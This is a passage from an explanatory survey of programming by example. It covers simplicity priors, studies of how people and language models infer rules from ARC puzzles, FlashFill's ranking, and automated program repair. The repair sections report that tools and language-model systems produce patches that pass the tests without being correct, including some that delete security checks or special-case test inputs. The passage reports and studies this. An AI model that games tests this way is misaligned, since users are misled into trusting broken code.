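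The second step is necessary because a language model can write the same rule as many different programs. Two programs that both return the last word should count as one rule with their combined weight. No procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, so the algorithm groups programs that agree on the test inputs. If none of the 64 test inputs contains a "van", a program that returns "van Gogh" for "Vincent van Gogh" falls into the same class as one that returns "Gogh", and the algorithm may return either.

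The third step measures information in bits, by how much an answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the right class. Chan and Cotterell prove that for a test input x this equals the uncertainty about the answer itself:

information(x) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and P(y) is the total weight of the programs that give answer y. The best question is therefore the one on which the surviving programs disagree most evenly.

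The table applies this to the three surname rules, with the weights they had after "Ada Lovelace" alone.

| Question | From the fifth character on (50%) | Second word (25%) | Last word (25%) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Berners-Lee | "Berners-Lee" | "Berners-Lee" | "Berners-Lee" | 0 bits |
| Alan Turing | " Turing" | "Turing" | "Turing" | 1 bit |
| Jean Paul Sartre | " Paul Sartre" | "Paul" | "Sartre" | 1.5 bits |

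For "Alan Turing" there are two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, so the user's answer gives 1 bit of information. For "Jean Paul Sartre" there are three, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected information is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This equals the total uncertainty about the rule, so any of the three answers leaves only one rule.

Well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the number of outputs a user must supply. If the most likely answer to a question has a probability of one half or less, any answer at least doubles the probability of every remaining class. When every question meets this condition, a target class that starts with a probability of 1/1,000 exceeds one half after at most nine answers. Wang and colleagues' system needs the correct output for every random input on which it checks a program. With the question-asking method, the computer compares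 the programs on all the test inputs, and the user supplies outputs only for the ones it asks about. However, this method's guarantee is looser. If the algorithm has found the right class, agreement with the target on 64 random inputs limits the error of a program with a prior probability of 1/1,000 to about 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

### When the questions stop too soon

Answers to the algorithm's questions eliminate classes but never change the ranking of those that remain. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact weights, the algorithm returns the wrong class if and only if some class fits every answer and has more prior weight than the target's class.

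The surname example would fail this way if the character-counting rule took 3 bits instead of 4. After "Ada Lovelace", that rule would have 67 percent of the weight. This is more than half, so the algorithm would return the rule without querying the user, although one question about "Jean Paul Sartre" would have exposed the mistake.

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on the version of CodeARC without function names, using six language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, small by current standards. The hidden function stood in for the user, so every answer was correct. They compared the algorithm with the benchmark's original method, in which the language model itself chooses what to ask and when to stop. The table shows four of the twelve comparisons.

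| Model | Starting examples | Correct, model alone | Correct, with algorithm | Examples used, model alone | Examples used, with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 10 | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points and the largest reduction in examples was 10.5, but they came from different models. The algorithm lowered accuracy for Ministral-8B.

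Asking questions improved accuracy, but the rule for choosing them accounted for little of the improvement. With one starting example, Olmo3-7B was right 24 percent of the time with questions and 16 percent of the time when the algorithm returned the heaviest class immediately. When the algorithm asked about random test inputs instead of using the rule, its accuracy was much the same, but it needed about one more example per run.

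The main limit on accuracy was the set of programs the language model proposed. In 13 to 49 percent of runs, depending on the model, no proposed program fitted all the answers. Accuracy rose with the number of programs sampled and was still rising at 256.

The other common failure is more serious for a user, because the algorithm stops and returns a wrong program as if it had succeeded. This happened in 34 to 63 percent of runs with one starting example. Of the runs that stopped with a majority class, between 28 and 48 percent returned a correct program, whereas more than half should have done so if the prior were accurate. The priors were miscalibrated, so the class with the most weight was right far less often than its weight implied.

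Runs that returned a program used fewer than three examples on average, out of a possible 30. A stricter stopping rule could therefore catch some of these errors by asking a few more questions. It can't help when all the surviving programs give the same wrong outputs, because no question distinguishes between them.

These figures may understate how well the priors would work for real users. The hidden functions come from programming exercises, and Chan and Cotterell note that these functions may not be the programs people would find most plausible. CodeARC marks a language model wrong if it guesses a more natural rule than the one in the exercise, but a person who gave the same examples might have meant the more natural rule.

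## Comparisons with people: whose rule does the solver find?

People who see a few examples also have to choose among many rules that fit, and they often agree on which one is natural. If people favor short rules, a simplicity prior may find the rule a person had in mind. But this works only if the person and the system measure a rule's length in similar languages.

### Which rules people find easy

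Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), tested whether people learn shorter logical rules more easily. Participants saw pictures of amoebas that differed in three or four binary features, such as nucleus size and shading. One screen showed every possible amoeba, with the members of an invented species in the top half and the rest in the bottom half. After 10 to 20 seconds the screen disappeared, and participants classified each amoeba in turn as a member or non-member of the species.

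Feldman measured a rule's length by counting the literals (mentions of a feature) in the shortest equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" shortens to "large", which has one literal. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter form, so its length is four. The experiment covered 41 types of rule, with six groups of 20 to 57 people. People made more mistakes on longer rules. Rule length and whether the species was the smaller or larger group on the screen explained about half of the variation in performance.

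The results also hint at the language in which people's rules are short. One rule in a family of six types includes an amoeba if it has none or exactly two of three features. Feldman's formula for it has ten literals. If the language also had a "differs from" operation, three would be enough, which is the minimum for any rule that depends on three features. People found this rule the hardest of the six, so they don't seem to use a language with that operation. Length also matches difficulty in this family a little less closely than Feldman reports. Feldman found the lengths by approximate methods, and one rule listed at six literals ("large but not dark, or neither large nor round") needs only four, which ties it with a rule that people find easier.

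Because participants saw every amoeba before the test, the experiment measured how easily they learned and remembered a rule, not which rule they would choose when several fit. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models that choice. Its learner builds logical rules with a grammar, and a rule's prior probability falls roughly exponentially with its number of symbols, much like the weight 2^(−L). Each example a rule gets wrong lowers the rule's weight but doesn't rule it out, because some examples may be mistakes. The learner predicts by combining all the rules according to their weights. Its predictions agreed well with people's judgments about new objects in several classic experiments, and with judgments about objects that had seven features.

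Many rules that people learn involve several steps. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), 389 people tried to learn 100 functions on lists of numbers. In each of up to 11 rounds per function, a participant saw an input list, guessed the output and then saw the correct output. Nearly everyone learned within three examples that 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. About half never learned a function that returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. On average, 52 percent of answers were right, and the average for individual functions ranged from 4 to 87 percent.

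Rule and colleagues compared these people with several program learners. The learner that matched them best had operations for revising programs, including one that compares stored examples and puts a variable wherever they differ. The program for the harder function above is long, but the recipe for deriving it is short, since it only involves storing the examples and then comparing them. The learner matched people well only when its prior penalized the length of both the program and the recipe. With 5,000 search steps per round, it was still close to human performance, while a similar learner without these operations did much worse.

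Even so, it failed on some functions that people found easy, such as adding up a list, reversing it or finding its largest number. In the learner's language, each of these requires a program that calls itself. People presumably already had concepts like "sum" and "reverse" from everyday life, so a rule that takes a long program in the learner's language can be short for them.

### Grid puzzles built on human concepts

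The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019, allows a more direct comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, where the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

Chollet based the ARC puzzles on notions that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. He also assumed that a simple combination of these notions that fits the examples is a better description than a complicated one. So the intended rule is meant to be the simplest one in a language of human concepts. A solver that uses a different language could select a different rule that still fits every example.

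In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference with ConceptARC, a set of 160 easier puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tests. They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as arrays of digits that stood for colors. The models had to state a rule in words and produce the output grid. The researchers compared the models' answers with those from an earlier study by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

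On output grids alone, the best model did slightly better than people. o3 got 77.1 percent right, people 73.0, Gemini 66.0 and Claude 60.2.

Members of the research team then judged the stated rules. They called a rule intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. The table shows results for models that could also write and run Python code. Being able to do so lowered their scores slightly.

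| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule, share of right grids | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Without Python, 22.4 percent of o3's right grids came with an unintended rule.

The figures for people leave out the 19 percent of their rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, unintended rules would make up about 22 percent of people's rules, close to o3's share. People also saw colors where the models received digits, and nobody has tested whether people would find similar shortcuts in arrays of digits. The judgments were fairly reliable. Four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, and any two agreed about 85 percent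 of the time on average.

### An unintended rule that is longer

In one puzzle, the intended rule removes the highest and lowest objects in the grid. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini's rule instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for each object's color, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong output for the test grid. The digits were arbitrary labels, and the colors in the picture have no order.

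Gemini's rule is longer than the intended one. Both rules require identifying the objects first, so the length of that step hardly affects the comparison. After that, the intended rule needs only the two extremes of one property, while Gemini's needs two properties and a way to break ties. A system that preferred the shorter of the two would have chosen the intended rule.

Language models don't reliably choose the shortest rule that fits, and an array of digits makes numerical patterns easy to find. Beger and colleagues counted words in the stated rules and found that people wrote more often about objects, shapes and lines, while the models wrote more often about cells, rows and values.

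An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. It gave the correct color by coincidence.

o3 often got a grid right while stating an unintended rule. With Python, it got 363 of the 480 grids right. The published percentages imply that it stated an unintended rule for about 76 of those and about 61 of the 117 it got wrong. Checking one new grid therefore exposed fewer than half of the unintended rules.

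Some of the 137 rules are probably equivalent to the intended ones in practice, because the researchers judged concepts and not outputs. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", for instance, Gemini checked whether a cell was next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid, which may give the right output for every puzzle of that kind.

### What wrong answers have in common

A right grid looks the same whatever rule produced it, but a wrong one can show where the solver's rule went astray. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used this idea to study 7,402 wrong answers to ARC puzzles from 1,387 people, after removing likely slips of the mouse. For each puzzle they had a reference program that carried out the intended rule. Their method works in three steps:

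1. A language model reads the reference program and one wrong grid, and suggests replacements for up to eight lines of the program.
2. The computer makes the changes and deletes any line that no longer affects the output.
3. It runs the new program and keeps it if the output matches the wrong grid, allowing for up to two different cells in grids of ten cells or more.

The method found at least one program for 49 percent of the wrong answers. On puzzles with a reference program written by a person, the programs for wrong answers were on average 19.1 percent shorter than the reference. In one puzzle, the intended rule tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that matches its surroundings. Some people used one fixed rotation or reflection instead, which made 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

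Part of this shortening comes from the method, which can replace or delete lines but cannot add them. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on correct grids, and those programs were 5.2 percent shorter. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is their estimate of how much people simplify.

That comparison may not remove the whole bias. The language model can reproduce a correct grid by leaving the program almost unchanged, but it must change something important to reproduce a wrong one. Such a change is more likely to leave other lines with no effect on the output, even if the person had no preference for simplicity. A control group of random wrong grids would help separate this effect from a preference for simplicity.

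The researchers also ran each program on the examples the person had seen. Of the wrong answers they could model, 20.9 percent came from a program that fitted some of the examples, and 1.7 percent from one that fitted all of them. The rest came from programs that fitted none. In one puzzle, the rule is to color the odd shape out red and the others blue. A common mistake was to color the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

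People's simple but wrong rules usually contradict an example on the screen, so a synthesizer that tests every candidate on the examples would have rejected more than 98 percent of them. These errors suggest that people give up some accuracy to keep a rule simple, as Goodman and colleagues' learner can. They are little evidence of how people choose between rules that fit every example.

People may also stop checking too soon. On the puzzles with handwritten programs, 41 percent of the errors that fit only some of the examples matched only those at the start of the list, while 17 percent matched only those at the end. LeGris and colleagues note that this pattern could also arise if puzzle designers put the easier examples first.

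### More effort leaves the errors that fit

LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much text it generates before it answers. The table covers the 400 puzzles with handwritten programs. "Extra shortening" is the difference from the programs for correct grids, in percentage points. The last two columns are shares of the wrong answers that the method could model.

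| Solver | Right answers | Extra shortening | Fitted some examples | Fitted all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 22.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 1.1% |

At lower effort, GPT-OSS-120B's errors corresponded to shorter programs that fitted fewer of the examples. This supports the idea that solvers oversimplify when they can't search for long. But people and models often differed in which puzzles they got right. The correlation between their success rates across puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models.

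The last column matters most for a user who can check only the examples. Its percentages rise with accuracy, but the stronger models also made far fewer errors. Multiplying each percentage by the number of modeled errors gives about 22 wrong answers that fit every example for Qwen3.5-27B, and 17, 19 and 24 for GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. Each model gave about 4,000 answers. More reasoning removed many errors that contradicted the examples but hardly changed the number that fit every example. These counts are small, and they cover only errors close to the reference program.

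### Short mistakes and long shortcuts

LeGris and colleagues found that wrong rules are shorter than intended ones, but Gemini's rule for the highest and lowest objects was longer. Their method could not have found Gemini's rule if that rule needed more lines than the reference program. They acknowledge that the method probably misses errors that elaborate on the intended rule, and such errors could be among the half of all wrong answers that it failed to reproduce.

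The two studies also differ in how often a wrong answer comes from a rule that fits every example. The share was 52 percent for o3 on ConceptARC and never above about 7 percent in LeGris and colleagues' study. The different models and puzzles may explain some of this gap. Another likely reason is that a rule based on the order of color codes has little in common with a reference program about objects, so changing a few lines of that program would rarely produce it. Beger and colleagues also judged whether a stated rule fit the examples by reading it, whereas LeGris and colleagues ran each program on them.

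The results suggest that a solver can miss the intended rule in two ways. A solver that stops early returns a rule too simple to fit all the examples. A stronger solver finds a rule that fits them all, but the rule may be complicated and based on the wrong features. Checking every example, as synthesizers already do, addresses the first error. A simplicity prior applied only to consistent programs protects against the second if the human concepts are short in its language.

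### One test grid or ten

If an unintended rule often passes one test, more tests should expose it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles around ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle is a program that can generate any number of grids, so they could give the solver three examples and then ten tests. They checked by hand that the examples determined the rule, and corrected the 6 percent of puzzles that were ambiguous or inconsistent.

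The best large model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the individual tests right. It solved at least one test in 93.2 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2 percent.

In 70 percent of puzzles, the model was right on some of the ten tests and wrong on others, so a user who checked only one new output could easily conclude that such a model had learned the rule. If the model had always got either all or none of a puzzle's tests right, it would have solved all ten in 63.5 percent of puzzles. The actual figure was lower, but higher than the about 1 percent expected if the model had the same, independent chance of success on every test.

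This pattern could come from an unintended rule that sometimes agrees with the intended one, or from a correct rule applied carelessly. Beger and colleagues' judgments suggest that both occur. When o3 produced a wrong grid, it had stated the intended rule 9 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Claude. Mondorf and colleagues didn't classify the rules behind their models' answers, so we can't tell the two causes apart in the ten-test results. They also don't report how consistently people solve these puzzles.

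The researchers tested the effect of more examples using a small neural network trained only on these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten tests in 2 percent of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3 percent, more than any of the large models managed with three. This fits the theory of generalization, but the extra examples also gave the network more practice at producing grids, which may account for some of the improvement.

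Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of how the models group puzzles by comparing Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity on pairs of puzzles after it had read the examples. Chance would put a puzzle closer to one of the same kind 50 percent of the time. In the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4 percent for puzzles with the same operation, such as recoloring or removing objects, and 64.5 percent for puzzles with the same concept, such as "inside and outside". The model's groups therefore follow the operations more closely than the concepts the designers started from. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that the model uses these groups to solve the puzzles.

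### Newer models and missing rule judgments

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. Whether the newer ones find the intended rule more often is harder to tell, because most tests record only their answers.

In a small follow-up experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#". The intended rules stayed the same, because the digits only stand for colors. GPT-5.2's score still fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent on the original ARC, and from about 23 percent to about 15 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The model may have relied on numerical patterns, or it may have had more practice with digits.

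Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, five tasks for each ARC puzzle. The models had to write a program for the puzzle's rule, judge whether pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They got between 63 and 89 percent of the ordinary test grids right, but passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. Some drop was inevitable, because five tasks give a model more chances to fail than one. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8 percent.

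Some of these failures had little to do with finding the rule. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. In most of these cases, then, the model could write the intended rule as working code but did not follow it on the other task. Judging a model by its stated rule therefore has limits, although in the ConceptARC study the stated rules matched the models' output grids more than 90 percent of the time.

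*PotARCin* also shows how much the intended rule depends on which inputs count. In one puzzle, every example is a three-by-three grid, and the position of a gray cell determines the color of its row. An earlier researcher wrote a program to generate more inputs for this puzzle, including wider grids divided into three regions. That extension fits the examples, but a solver has little reason to guess it from them. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on such broader sets of inputs, only about 3 percent passed. It would be odd to say that all the others follow unintended rules, because the examples gave no sign that those inputs mattered.

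The latest models are tested on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive environments instead of fixed grids. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

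These scores measure whether the model succeeded, not which rule it used. An environment that takes many actions to solve probably gives a mistaken rule more chances to fail than a single grid does, so success there is stronger evidence that the model's rule works.

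## Observation: spreadsheets, program repair and coding agents

An unintended rule lowers a solver's score on a benchmark, but in working software somebody goes on to use its output. This happens with Excel's FlashFill, tools that repair faulty programs, and coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code on their own. In each case, a preference for short programs may have caused the error, but so may weak tests or a reward for passing them.

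### Millions of programs in a small graph

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes how FlashFill stores millions of consistent programs, which it cannot list one at a time. For the output "Lovelace", the algorithm draws nine points, one before each letter and one at the end, and connects each point to every later one. Each of the 36 connections stands for a piece of the output, such as "Love", and holds every expression that could produce that piece, either by copying it from the input or by printing it as fixed text. A program is a route from the first point to the last, with one expression chosen for each connection. There are 128 routes, because the output can be cut or left uncut at each of the seven gaps between letters.

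The expressions on a connection also share storage. To copy text, a program needs a start and an end, and it can describe each in many ways, such as "the fifth character" or "just after the first space". If there are 100 descriptions of the start and 100 of the end, the system stores only those 200 descriptions, which combine into 10,000 expressions.

When the user adds a second example, the algorithm builds a second graph and keeps only what the two have in common. If nothing is left, it sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that separates the groups. It uses as few groups as it can because, as Gulwani points out, giving every example its own group would always fit the examples but would not generalize at all.

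### From a hand-set order to a learned one

Gulwani invoked Occam's razor and set by hand an order of preference among the programs in the graph. Programs that join fewer pieces came first. The order also favored finding a position by a pattern over counting characters, broad classes of characters over narrow ones, and copying from the input over fixed text. Gulwani called some of these choices subjective. Only the preference for fewer pieces is about length in the ordinary sense.

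Singh and Gulwani later compared this order with a ranking function learned from other tasks. The table shows the average over ten runs and the counts from one run with 123 test tasks, each with five examples.

| | Hand-set order | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks learned from at most two | 18 | 110 |
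| Tasks not learned before the examples ran out | 72 | 4 |

Two of their tasks show why a fixed order works poorly. One user wants "Mr. Roger" from "Roger", so the "r" in "Mr." must be fixed text. Another wants "M.Sipser" from "Mark Sipser", so the "M" must come from the input. Both are single letters that occur in the input, so a general preference for either copying or fixed text gets one of them wrong. The learned ranking also uses other clues, such as whether the letter is a capital and whether its neighbors are fixed text.

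Singh and Gulwani labelled programs automatically. They took every program that fitted one example of a training task and counted it as correct if it fitted the other examples too. They then adjusted the weights of the clues so that, as often as possible, at least one correct program outranked all the incorrect ones.

The zero in the table makes simplicity look worse than it is. In Gulwani and Jain's test, the shortest program was right 37 percent of the time after one example. *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues, 2019) describes the same test and adds that it first excluded programs that print a fixed text. The test measured length by counting operations, and by that measure such a program is always the shortest when there is only one example. Measured in bits, the program that prints "Lovelace" was long. So the shortest program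 can be a useless constant or a sensible rule, depending on how one measures length.

The learned ranking was right on 67 percent of tasks after one example and 83 percent after two. Its lead over choosing the shortest program shrank from 30 percentage points to 14 with the second example. Microsoft's products at the time used a ranking that experts had tuned by hand over about two years. It did slightly better, with 72 and 85 percent, but the experts had also tuned it on the test tasks. The short list of general preferences fell out of use, while careful hand-tuning continued for years.

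Even the tuned ranking made mistakes that a person would spot at once. In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani (2017) tested it on adding "Dr." before first names. Given the input "Rebecca" and the output "Dr. Rebecca", it chose a program that turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver", because the program made the "r" in "Dr." by copying the first letter of the name in lowercase. The paper traces the error to the ranking's preferences for avoiding fixed text and for copying the beginning of the input. A ranking learned from the structure of programs made the same mistake.

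To fix this, they looked at what each program does when it runs. The faulty program copies the first letter of "Rebecca" and then the whole name, so it reads the same letter twice, which intended programs seldom do. They also ran each candidate on the rest of the column and checked whether the outputs looked alike. In one task, the user wanted to add missing closing brackets and gave the example "[CPT-00350" with the answer "[CPT-00350]". The simple program adds a bracket to everything, so it turns "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]". That output looks different from the others, so the new ranking preferred a more complex program that adds a bracket only where one is missing.

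With all these clues, the ranking was right on 83.5 percent of held-out text tasks, compared with 76.4 percent for the hand-tuned ranking. The test set favored both, since Ellis and Gulwani added examples to each task until a correct program was among the top 1,000. In the surname column, this method might well mark down "second word" for producing a lower-case "van" among capitalized names, but it would have no basis for marking down a program that produced "Gogh".

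In these cases the preference for simplicity was at fault. The correct program was in the language and fitted the examples, but the ranking put another one above it. One of Gulwani's cases has a different cause. A colleague, Ben Zorn, wanted to count visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures". The language had no way to test for that word, so a better ranking could not have helped. FlashFill's prototype instead learned to select addresses with six slashes, which was correct for every address in the data. But Zorn's statistics were weekly, and a new page at the same depth in another directory would have broken the rule.

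### Errors that users did not see

John Walkenbach, who has written books about Excel, warned that FlashFill's results may contain "exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully". *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes this warning and tests two ways of exposing such exceptions. The paper's system, FlashProg, extracts tables from text files. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and the system highlights the others it infers the user wants.

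The first interface, Program Navigation, shows the learned program in English. The user can click on a part of it, such as "the second line", and pick from up to five alternatives. The other, Conversational Clarification, runs the top program and some close variants on the user's file. At the first place where two of their outputs differ, it prompts the user to choose which text to highlight, or neither, and treats the reply as a new example. The methods in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) and in later work by Chan and Cotterell instead search for the most informative question.

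In the study, 29 people extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. Each person used the highlighting alone for one file, Program Navigation for another and Conversational Clarification for the third. The researchers picked 31 values across the three files that were easy to get wrong, and they didn't tell participants about errors. For instance, a straightforward extraction from the log misses one of five experiments, and therefore more than 140 values.

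People made fewer errors with Conversational Clarification than with highlighting alone (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 1 in 100 studies). The improvement with Program Navigation had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, although Mayer and colleagues describe both improvements as significant. Neither interface detectably changed how long people took.

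Users rated Conversational Clarification 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and Program Navigation 4.2. Only 13 of the 29 used Program Navigation, while 27 answered the clarifying questions. Mayer and colleagues suspect this is because the questions appear unprompted, whereas users turn to Program Navigation only when they already think something is wrong.

Users' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. People who made more errors were somewhat less confident, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and may be due to chance (p = 0.07). More than 50 other people quit before the end of the study, so those who finished were probably more patient than the average spreadsheet user.

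Showing people the program doesn't easily solve the problem. Users of a related tool in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, complained that they couldn't see how it worked, so Microsoft added an option to display the top-ranked program. But one expert responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

### What has joined FlashFill

FlashFill fills cells with fixed text. Its successor, Formula by Example, uses the same kind of search and ranking but returns a formula that the user can read, edit and reuse (Solodkin, 2023, *More on Formula by Example*, Microsoft's Excel blog). By October 2025, Formula by Example was available in Excel for the web, and in Excel for Windows for subscribers to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. FlashFill is still in use.

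A formula is easier to check than a column of text, but it also keeps producing results, right or wrong, when the data change. A commenter on Solodkin's post objects to ROW()-1, the formula suggested for numbering the rows of a table. It gives 1, 2, 3 as long as the table starts at the top of the sheet, but gives the wrong numbers if someone inserts rows above the table. The commenter suggests subtracting the row number of the table's header instead of 1. That formula is longer, and both fit the numbers the user typed, so a preference for the shorter one would choose the formula that breaks.

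Language models have since given users other ways to get a formula. *Introducing formula completion* (Solodkin, 2025) describes a Copilot feature that suggests formulas as the user writes them. Copilot also accepts requests in plain language, such as Microsoft's "Extract the state out of the customer address." In such a request the user states the purpose, which a single example leaves open. Microsoft also previewed a function that let users call Copilot from inside a cell, but *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (Microsoft, 2026) set its end for September 14, 2026, and directed users to the Copilot side pane.

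### Patches that delete the problem

Automated program repair starts from a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The tool changes the code until every test passes. The tests take the place of the user's examples, and a patch that passes them but breaks something else is an unintended rule. Researchers in this field say such a patch overfits the tests.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the published patches of three such tools. They also built a fourth, Kali, that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a function return early.

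| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | Patch really passes the tests | Patch is correct | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

The last column counts patches and the others count bugs, since a tool can produce several patches for one bug. Many reported fixes failed the recheck because some test scripts checked only whether the program ended without an error code, not what it printed. Some of the deletions removed security checks and introduced new vulnerabilities.

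Weak tests let GenProg's incorrect deletions through, and a preference for simplicity probably doesn't explain most of them, even though a deletion is about the simplest patch there is. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the wrongly repaired bugs with tests that exposed the bad patches, it found no patches at all. GenProg can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, and for most of these bugs its search space probably contained no correct patch for a ranking to prefer.

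A later tool, Prophet, searches a richer set of possible changes and orders them with a ranking learned from patches people wrote. It produced correct patches for 14 of the bugs, 12 more than GenProg. As with FlashFill, information about what people usually write helped, though Prophet's larger search space must account for part of the gain.

Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting more systematically in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a university programming course. Each assignment had two independent test sets, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool to exercise every branch of a model solution. The researchers gave the repair tool one set and judged its patch by the other.

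Patches often passed the first set of tests but broke behavior that only the second set covered. Tests that covered less of the program led to worse patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair (which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) often made it worse. The students, who could see how many tests they passed but not the tests themselves, also overfitted.

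Smith and colleagues found that simplifying a patch by trimming it to its essential changes did not make it less likely to overfit, contrary to a claim in earlier work. A patch that passes by deleting a check, for example, contains little that can be trimmed.

The problem also affects other tools and code not written by students. Lo, Le Goues and colleagues found in 2018 that repair tools based on program synthesis overfit too. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues later studied four repair techniques on real Java programs.

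Language models now do much of this work, and they write far better patches. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches by three such systems for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. Of the patches that passed the tests, 29.6 percent behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. Many of those differences may be harmless, but the researchers inspected the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong.

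### When a lookup table is shorter than the rule

A program can also pass tests by recognizing each test input and returning the expected answer. Programmers call this special-casing, and in the extreme case the program is just a lookup table. Whether a simplicity prior prevents special-casing depends on the number of tests.

One of the student assignments was to find the median of three numbers, a, b and c. In a small language with "min" and "max", the general rule is

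max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)).

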